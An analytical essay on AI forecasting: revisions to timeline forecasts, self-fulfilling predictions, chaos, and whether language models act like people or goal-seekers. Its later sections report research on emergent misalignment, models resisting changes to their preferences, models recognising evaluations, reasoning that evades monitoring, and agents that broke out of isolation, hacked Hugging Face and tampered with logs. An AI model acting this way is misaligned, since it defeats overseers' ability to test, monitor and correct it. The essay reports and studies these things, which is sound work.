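The later dates at the start of 2026 came mostly from corrections to the group's model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks down the change for one milestone, an AI that outclasses the best human programmers. With Lifland's settings, the AI's predicted arrival moved five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, as Solomonoff's equations did in 1985, and it also had a bug. Two more years came from expecting slower growth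 in chips and staff, and from counting the computing power that experiments need. The last year came from new estimates of the model's inputs, of which only 0.6 years was due to AI progressing more slowly than expected.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to 75%.

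AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept to the fast trend in time horizons, so the two forecasters shortened their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months, from his forecast. No measurement had settled how to read the trend, so this cut was a judgement.

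In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two forecasting methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Their dates barely moved, and they wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident".

Less than three months later, a report by METR surprised them. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news account, reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that the company's models had gained about 29 points a year on a combined benchmark score since October 2025, up from about 15. The new pace was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

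Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used that figure. Even under Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of reaching that speed by November was less than 4%. In August he gave even odds that AI would make human AI researchers obsolete before 2029. He and his co-authors now all think this will probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

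Their simple extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7, and a later date when they also required those runs to show a speed-up of just 1.2 in May.

The new dates depend heavily on one uncertain number. METR judged that growth in training computing could not explain the acceleration, but removed the supporting evidence from the public report. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace as low as 1.3 times the old one. If AI's share of the speed-up were still 80%, its contribution would be a speed-up of only 1.24. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that many other forecasters also reconsidered their dates after the report, and that many sceptics had doubts. The forecasters' agreement adds little evidence, because they were reacting to the same report.

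The faulty model of April 2025 gave dates closer to the group's present view than the repaired one did. This shows that a better model can produce a worse forecast if the trend used in it is too slow. The closer match doesn't prove the faulty model right, because two errors can cancel and none of the final dates has arrived.

### Who underestimated what

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

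| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
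| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematical problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026 | None (most forecasters) | None |

Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three benchmarks before these 18 months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

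A different selection of forecasts gives a different result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of the most prominent public predictions. By August 2026 five had come due. The only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a small sample, and selecting prominent predictions favors bold ones. Two of the failed predictions, that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, also depended on how quickly employers would adopt AI, whereas Todd's largest surprises concerned what AI could do in tests.

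Prominent sceptics have also made inaccurate predictions. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked a November 2024 talk in which Zitron described Meta as a dying company. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025.

The most cautious recent dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a panel in April and May 2026. It defines the target as a commercial AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. The superforecasters' median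 is 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' probability reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

In the same survey, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching eight hours takes 2.4 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that would happen in early 2027. The experts were therefore assuming a sharp slowdown. Before the survey closed, METR had already put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

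Long-range forecasts also shift with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Korzekwa and others at AI Impacts, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. It gave the same chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. Machines that could do every task better than people should be able to do every job, so most of the 69-year gap probably reflects how people respond to the two questions.

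### Wrong about the pace or wrong about the machine

Most of these errors were about pace. The AI Futures Project changed its dates when it revised its estimates of how fast time horizons grow and how much AI speeds up research. None of the changes followed from a discovery about AI's motives. Todd explains his misses in a similar way. Early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the older trend. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20% on a logarithmic scale. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

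Mathematics is the main exception. The researchers surveyed in 2024 expected AI to take thirty years to solve a Millennium Prize problem, which hardly any human mathematician will ever do. AI solved one while it was still failing at some debugging that researchers can do. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Forecasters probably erred here by assuming that what is hard for humans would be hard for AI, though they also underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics.

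Assuming that AI will be very unlike people can also mislead forecasters. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for proposing smart contracts, argued that machines would remain extreme specialists and would easily beat any general intelligence in the marketplace, because modern economies reward specialisation. However, the leading commercial systems of 2026 are general models, each sold for programming, writing and research, though their abilities are uneven, as Szabo expected.

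The forecasters who used the brain only as a benchmark for computing power did fairly well. The AI Futures Project thinks that Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, probably beat most of their contemporaries. Since 2001, Legg has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

The record isn't enough to fully separate the two kinds of error, because almost every forecast that can be scored is about when a number will reach some level. Few people wrote forecasts, with dates and probabilities, of what AI systems would try to do.

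### What nobody can know yet

Better judgement would have avoided many of these misses, but some limits apply to any forecaster. The philosopher Karl Popper set out one in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover, because anyone who knew tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it.
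3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper applied the second step to machines as well as people, arguing that no predictor can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. He still thought some social predictions were possible, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions.

Popper's argument rules out predicting what a discovery will contain, but not when it will come or what will follow from it. No one in 2024 could have written down the solution to the Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in 2026, but someone could have guessed the year correctly.

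Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress by "grind", which takes mainly work and money, from progress by insight, which is harder to predict. People predict the timing of grind quite well, and even video games, which need plenty of creative work, usually appear within a reasonable time of the announced date. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproven. Mathematicians rarely tried to predict when someone would prove it. The timing of AI seemed even harder to predict because nobody could say which insights were missing.

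Later events weakened the distinction between grind and insight. Developers made much of their recent progress by spending more on training, which is grind, and the resulting systems now solve problems that people thought required insight. If that continues, the timing of discoveries may become easier to forecast, while their content stays unpredictable, as Popper argued. Faster research would also fit more discoveries into the period any forecast covers, so their unpredictable content would matter sooner.

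### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect whether it comes true. A government that believes AI will soon replace human researchers may ban its development, which could make the forecast false. Chip companies helped Moore's law hold by planning their products around it.

This doesn't always make an accurate public forecast impossible. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of AI replacing researchers by some date is 60% if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a probability F leads people to slow down, which lowers the chance to

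0.6 − 0.4F.

Suppose publishing a forecast changes the chance of the event, so that the true chance is 0.6 − 0.4 × the published probability. Publishing 60% would make the true chance 36%, but publishing 43% would be about right, because 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.43 is about 0.43. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast that remains correct after publication exists whenever the outcome changes smoothly with what the forecaster publishes.

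A forecast that remains correct after it is published may not exist if people react to it abruptly. For example, an event might have a 70% chance of happening after any forecast below 50%, while a forecast of 50% or more triggers a ban that cuts the chance to 10%. Every probability a forecaster could publish would then be wrong.

Lifland and colleagues urge companies and governments to slow down, but they forecast what will happen without a substantial deliberate slowdown, so a pause would not refute them. Their dates are therefore less useful for predicting what will actually happen, because that also requires estimating how likely a pause is.

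To find the number that stays correct after publication, a forecaster has to know how readers will react. As long as the readers whose reactions affect the outcome are people, this has little to do with how AI thinks. How AI thinks would matter a great deal if AI systems read forecasts about themselves and had some reason to prove them wrong.

### Errors that double

In a chaotic system, a tiny error about the present grows until the forecast is useless. The prediction horizon is the time beyond which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages. If errors double every D months, the horizon is

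D × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ present error).

Suppose errors double every month, and the present error is 1% of the size that would make the forecast useless. The horizon is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 months. With measurements a thousand times better, it is log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 months. Each thousandfold improvement adds only about ten months, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

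*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) shows how small errors limit prediction, using a simple rule: square a number, subtract 1.9, and repeat once a second. If the starting value is off by one ten-billionth, predictions hold for 49 seconds. Making that error a million times smaller extends this to only 74 seconds. It remains predictable throughout that the number will stay between −2 and 2. The paper also cites research that puts the limit for predicting local weather at 15 to 16 days, however good the data become.

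The paper goes too far in concluding that a superintelligence might be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning. Kaj Sotala answered similar arguments in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) by noting that there can be a limit to prediction without people being near it. In a large forecasting contest, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were 100 days ahead, though they had no advantage in expertise on most of the questions. This suggests that human forecasters in general had not reached the limit.

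An agent can also get the result it wants without predicting what will happen on the way, if it can correct its course as a thermostat does. A powerful AI that kept steering towards the same result might make that result more predictable, even if everything else stayed chaotic.

AI progress doesn't look chaotic on the evidence so far. When a forecaster has the wrong growth rate, the error in the logarithm of capability grows in proportion to time. Halving the error in the rate therefore doubles how far ahead the forecast is useful, whereas halving the starting error in the chaotic example adds only one month. Most of the capability forecasts that missed in Todd's review seem to have used the wrong growth rate, which better measurement could correct.

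Politics may be closer to the chaotic case. Sotala quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Which company or government controls the most advanced AI could depend on similarly small accidents, and learning how the AI works would not remove that uncertainty.

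### What a singularity adds

Szabo based his main objection to the singularity on this ordinary kind of unpredictability. If a singularity is a point past which we can't predict, he argued, the stock market is already a rolling singularity, and so is much of the weather. He saw nothing new in an unpredictable future, since futurists already have a bad record. He pointed out that few people in the 1440s imagined a society in which most people could read, and few in the early 1950s foresaw life after the sexual revolution.

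The objection works against anyone who defines a singularity only by the failure of prediction. But markets and weather still have long-run averages that forecasters can use past the prediction horizon. An investor who can't predict next week's prices knows roughly what shares have returned over decades, and a meteorologist who can't forecast a particular day next July knows it will probably be warmer than a day in January.

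A singularity might change the averages themselves. Past figures for wages, economic growth or the length of a research project come from a world in which people do nearly all the thinking. If machines take over that work, those figures become much less useful for forecasting past the horizon. Szabo's examples show that this has happened before, since averages from before printing were a poor guide to literate Europe. But that change took centuries, and people could collect new figures as it happened.

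A singularity could compress such a change into a few years and also shorten the horizon. If human affairs ran ten times as fast, errors that now double every month would double every three days, and the 6.6 months in the example would shrink to about three weeks. Fast copies of ordinary people would have both effects if there were enough of them to do most of the world's work.

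## Whether language models behave as people, as goal-seekers or as neither, 2020–2026

Hanson's emulations would have behaved like people because they were copies of people, and the machines that Omohundro and Bostrom described would have pursued a goal. The language models that arrived after 2020 fitted neither description well. They were neural networks that learned from enormous amounts of human writing, and their makers neither copied a brain nor wrote down a goal. The 1998 debate about predicting AI had to rely on analogies with goldfish and insects, but researchers could now test their predictions on real systems.

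### From predicting text to playing an assistant

Developers build a language model in two main stages:

1. In pretraining, the network sees the beginning of a document and predicts what comes next. An automatic procedure adjusts the network to improve its predictions, over a vast collection of books, articles, computer code and online conversations.
2. In post-training, developers give the network conversations between a user and an assistant. They reinforce helpful and accurate replies and discourage harmful ones. More recently they have also rewarded models for solving hard problems, which teaches them to reason at length before answering.

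Pretraining already requires a model of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a network must track what each of them knows and wants. After pretraining alone, it can also act as a crude assistant, because a helpful reply is the most likely continuation of text that looks like a conversation with someone helpful. Post-training makes such replies the norm.

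Human-sounding behaviour therefore has a simple explanation that doesn't require the network to work like a brain. Forecasters also can't infer from this behaviour which human features the system shares. A model that writes like a person might still have difficulty with different tasks or pursue different goals.

### Expecting a model to fail where a person would

People usually judge a colleague's ability from a few examples, assuming, for instance, that someone who can do university physics can also do school arithmetic. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how well this habit works with language models. Participants in an online survey estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972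 such judgements, on questions from 79 tasks.

For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate, but BERT, a small language model, learned to predict the changes with a score of 0.81, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Vafa and colleagues then used BERT to estimate what people would expect of eight models, and compared those expectations with the models' actual answers.

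The result depended on how serious a wrong answer would be. For users who rely on a model whenever they think it more likely right than wrong, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best. It scored 0.569, against 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. For users who want to be 99% sure, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca first with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues concluded that large models can cause false confidence. However, the gap at the strict threshold is small and rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the level of the scores is more informative than their order. At that threshold, a score reflects almost entirely how much people doubted the model on questions it went on to get wrong. All eight models scored below 0.4, so people would on average have given each model a better than 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong.

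Users can even get worse results from a more capable model. In an example from the same paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who has seen the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all three kinds of problem. If the user asks equal numbers of each, a third of the answers will be wrong. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic gets no wrong answers.

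Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for questions so easy that models never fail them. They tested 32 models from three families on addition, anagrams, geography, science, and editing text and data, with 15 wordings of each kind of request. They also asked people how hard the questions seemed. On average, the models failed more often on questions that people found harder, but there was almost never a range of difficulty in which a model never failed. GPT-4 came close on science questions, but on most tasks it improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might fail when someone wrote "Add 3913 and 92" and succeed with "3913 + 92 =".

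The later models' errors in the study were also harder to notice, because these models produced plausible wrong answers where early ones had often produced nothing that counted as an answer. People whom Zhou and colleagues asked to check the answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognised as hard.

Those models date from 2020 to 2023, and newer models no longer make the same arithmetic mistakes. More recent work has found subtler departures from human patterns. *Beyond accuracy* reports a test of twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, with three runs each. Several models made no mistakes on the runs they completed but failed another run entirely. A person who had done the job perfectly twice would rarely fail entirely the third time. A single trial is therefore a less reliable guide to a model's abilities than to a job applicant's.

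Language models' errors can also be more regular than a comparison with humans suggests. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models answered nearly every question correctly, but models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest ones. Overlapping training data may explain this. Such errors are easier to foresee because finding one model's mistakes helps predict the others'.

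### Predicting the character

The human analogy may predict what a system tries to do better than what it can do. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, argue that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend predicting the system's behavior by asking what this character would do, as a reader might with a character in a novel. They don't claim the idea is new and credit several earlier writers.

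Their best evidence comes from the side effects of training. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and it then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world. The model may have learned what sort of character it was playing, since a person who secretly sabotages a customer's program is more likely than most to be malicious. If so, the effect should disappear when the users in the training examples ask for insecure code, because supplying it is then no sign of malice. It did disappear, although the code was the same. Researchers trained another model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

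Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. In a version of GPT-4o that had become malicious through training on a narrow task, researchers found a pattern of activity that made the harmful behaviour worse when strengthened and reduced it when suppressed. The same pattern was active when the network processed quotations from morally questionable characters.

This is stronger evidence than a model's expressions of joy or frustration, which it could copy from human text even if they had little to do with its other behaviour. But the persona account mostly explains results that researchers already had, and it has only a short record of predicting new ones.

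Some of the mistakes language models make seem unlike anything a human character would do. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. One model, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant. Likewise, an author who thinks that water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too, without meaning them to be ignorant. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the account harder to refute, because any strange behaviour could be put down to the network portraying the character badly. To test the account, a researcher has to say beforehand which behaviour comes from the character and which from the network's limits.

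If the account is right, language models have at least roughly human motives but not human strengths and weaknesses, like Vinge's prisoner in the house. That would make their intentions easier to forecast. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from recognisable traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than from drives nobody could have imagined.

Researchers are unsure how much of a language model's behaviour is explained by the Assistant, the character it is trained to simulate. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that is useful. At the other, the network has no more goals than the laws of physics do, and only the simulated character wants anything. An intermediate possibility is that the network learns when to switch between characters. Suppose it can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025,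 and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to answer as Alice and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system would then mislead its users even though neither character lies. A forecaster who understood both characters perfectly would not foresee this without also understanding the switch.

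One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes as the user. Researchers wrote a user message in which a coin toss decides whether the Assistant gets a probability puzzle (heads) or a request to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply (tails). They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the model with only pretraining typically gave the two results about equal probability. This counts against treating the finished model as a neutral predictor of text, but it fits several of the other views.

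### Consistent preferences and inconsistent work

A forecaster can also set the character aside and ask whether a model behaves as though it had a coherent goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, listed 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They had 23 language models choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders. They then looked for a set of utilities that would account for the choices. In their model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a random spread σ, and the chance that the AI prefers x to y is

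Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If one outcome is on average one unit better than another and both spreads are 0.5, the AI chooses the better one about 92% of the time.

Such utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences of the kind that keep Omohundro's traveller driving between three cities. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options were circular, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. Nobody had deliberately trained the models to meet these consistency conditions, which Armstrong and his co-authors doubted an agent would face much pressure to meet.

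The preferences partly carried over into free answers. The researchers asked, for instance, which painting from a particular museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option they had given the highest utility a little over 60% of the time. This is much better than chance when there are many options, but more than a third of the answers named a different option.

Some of the results fit the argument that nearly all goal-seekers share certain instrumental goals. Larger models were less willing to have their preferences changed, as Bostrom had expected of intelligent agents. But they also tended to dislike outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, contrary to what that argument alone would predict. Other preferences would have been hard to predict from any general theory. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese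 life. The same model might deny this preference if asked directly, so a model's own account of its values is a poor guide even to its other answers.

All these choices were between sentences and had no consequences. Because the study combines the two orders, a model that always picks the first option is scored as indifferent between the outcomes rather than inconsistent.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested consistency in a different way. They had models attempt the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the resulting error into two parts:

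error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers called variance's share of the total the incoherence of the errors. An AI that steadily pursues the wrong goal has high bias and low incoherence. For a single software test that a program either passes (1) or fails (0), the calculation is short:

| Chance of passing | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
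|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

A model can therefore fail rarely and still be highly incoherent. The model in the last row is by far the most reliable of the three, but its rare failures follow no pattern. On this measure, a model could become more incoherent simply because it has stopped failing the same tests every time.

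The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. On all the tasks, errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Harder questions need longer reasoning, which might have explained this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

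Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, although Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy. In a simpler experiment, they trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

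That experiment also suggests that the two studies need not conflict, because a model can have a consistent goal and still get inconsistent results, like a golfer who always aims at the hole but misses in a different direction each time. *Utility Engineering* measured which outcomes a model picks in a single step, and *The Hot Mess of AI* measured how reliably a model carries out long tasks. They come closest to conflicting on questions about a model's own future. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different reply nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected, and an average over many answers could hide this variation.

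Mazeika and colleagues think they are seeing the beginnings of goal-directed behaviour, whereas Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The second forecast goes further than its evidence, which mainly concerns how models fail at the right goal rather than whether they will acquire a wrong one. The tasks had known right answers, and the researchers believed that the models' training had rewarded roughly what people wanted. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve.

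Which kind of failure is more common affects how predictable the results are. Suppose a million copies of a model each do a task on which they fail 1% of the time, independently of one another. Nobody can predict which copies will fail, but the total will almost certainly be between 9,700 and 10,300. If instead every copy shares a flaw that the task has a 1% chance of triggering, either all of them fail or none do. Incoherent errors therefore make the overall result easier to predict, even though each action is harder to predict. Engineers can also reduce incoherent errors by averaging several attempts. Averaging 32 independent attempts cuts the variance to 1/32, but it doesn't help if the first attempt does something irreversible, such as deleting files.

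Copies that communicate are not independent. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave tests of hacking ability to roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. One incident cannot show how common such behaviour is, but a long joint effort like this is hard to describe as random error. It resembles what a forecaster would expect from agents that pursue a goal and treat barriers as problems to solve.

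### Measuring abilities separately

Comparing a model to a person or attributing a goal to it does little to predict whether it will succeed at a task it has never tried. An average test score doesn't help much more. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on questions from an American mathematics competition, but that score doesn't show which problems it will get right.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, proposed comparing what a task demands with what a system can do. They used 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability, namely how unusual it is and how much work it contains. The method has four steps:

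1. A language model rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on every scale, following written instructions that people can also apply.
2. The AI system answers a set of rated questions. The full set has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.
3. For each scale, researchers plot the system's success against the level of demand and estimate its ability from the curve.
4. A statistical program learns which combinations of demands the system can handle. It then predicts success on a new question from that question's ratings.

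For example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It has more than enough ability on three of the scales, but the second demand is too high. An engineer can therefore see why the system is likely to fail and which ability would have to improve.

The researchers tried this with 15 language models. The ratings gave better predictions than programs that worked directly from the text of the questions, and the advantage was greatest for new tasks and new benchmarks. Forecasters of advanced AI most need predictions about unfamiliar tasks. *Scales++* (2025) reused 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, so that evaluating a model takes less computation.

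Separating the amount of work from the ability it requires also prevents the common mistake of assuming that a longer task requires more ability. A model that gets simple sums right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. A test that demands ten correct answers in a row looks much harder but requires no better arithmetic. METR's time horizon does not separate amount of work from ability, because a task can take a person a long time either by being difficult or by having many easy steps.

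The scales draw heavily on human psychology, but Zhou and colleagues don't assume that an AI has human strengths and weaknesses. They found that a model's scores for knowledge depended mostly on its size, while training in long reasoning raised its scores for logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds. Dropping that assumption made AI easier to predict here, but only because the researchers could replace it with measurements. The method requires results from the system itself, so it can't profile a model that hasn't been built. It also predicts only whether an answer will be right, not what an agent will attempt.

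### When a model recognises a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. A 2025 experiment by Hua and others, which Marks and colleagues recount, shows how that assumption can fail. The researchers trained a language model on documents stating that it adds type hints, which are labels for kinds of data, to its Python code only during evaluations. These descriptions were enough to make the model add type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

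Tests can provide much less evidence when the model recognises them. If a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 independent test runs, an evaluator can be about 95% confident that the rate of harm in such runs is below an upper limit of 0.3%. But if the model recognised the test in 900 of them, and would behave well in those however it behaves in ordinary use, only the other 100 are evidence about ordinary use, and the upper limit rises to about 3%. An evaluator who doesn't know how often the model recognised the test can't calculate the correct limit.

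Developers have tried to get around this by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, which is the best record of what a model is trying to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company tries not to reward or penalise this reasoning, so that training gives a model no direct incentive to hide anything there. He reports that OpenAI can rely on the method less and less, because newer, more capable models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any down. Their reasoning also increasingly mixes with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise.

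### Will later systems stay human-like?

Pachocki expects the human analogy to get worse. He argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process, so nobody can assume that it will extend human principles to new situations as people would. The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept to the rule against tricking people into helping them, but they broke other rules that were just as much in the spirit of their training. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and Pachocki thinks people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He describes large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them.

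Pachocki also sees a weakness in relying on a well-behaved character, because a model whose reasoning seems decent may learn to bend that reasoning to fit its objective if developers train it hard enough on very difficult objectives. Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training could create goals that don't belong to any character, since programs trained from scratch to play chess have goals but no human model to imitate. But their account did not seem to predict behaviour any less well during 2025, they say, when post-training grew substantially. That is an informal impression from inside one company, and Pachocki's evidence also comes largely from inside a single company. If he is right, the human analogy will fail first for the systems that people most need to predict.

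Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject both the assumption that an AI will think like a person and the assumption that it will have the limits people expect of a machine. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Kasparov, who declared in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996 Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn for a long-term advantage, a move he had thought only a human would make. The program found the move by searching far enough ahead. Kasparov was right that it lacked human intuition about such positions, but wrong to conclude that it could not find the moves people use that intuition to find.

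The two authors apply the same standard to forecasts of disaster. They reject the claim that AI systems will take revenge for unpaid work, because a machine can be intelligent without the mechanisms that make people vengeful. They also reject the idea that an AI would destroy humanity blindly, like a runaway lawnmower, because a capable system would know what its operators had meant. They expect a new kind of entity that is indifferent to people and does strange things nobody asked for.

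Marks and colleagues take the possibility of revenge more seriously. If the Assistant is a human-like character that believes people have mistreated it, the network may portray it as resentful, and it might sabotage its developer. The network's training on human writing is a reason to think this could happen, so Marks and colleagues don't quite make the error that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which is to assume human emotions "without further argument". The machine wouldn't need to feel anything, only to continue the story as a person might. Marks and colleagues disagree with Pachocki about whether this argument still holds after much more training.

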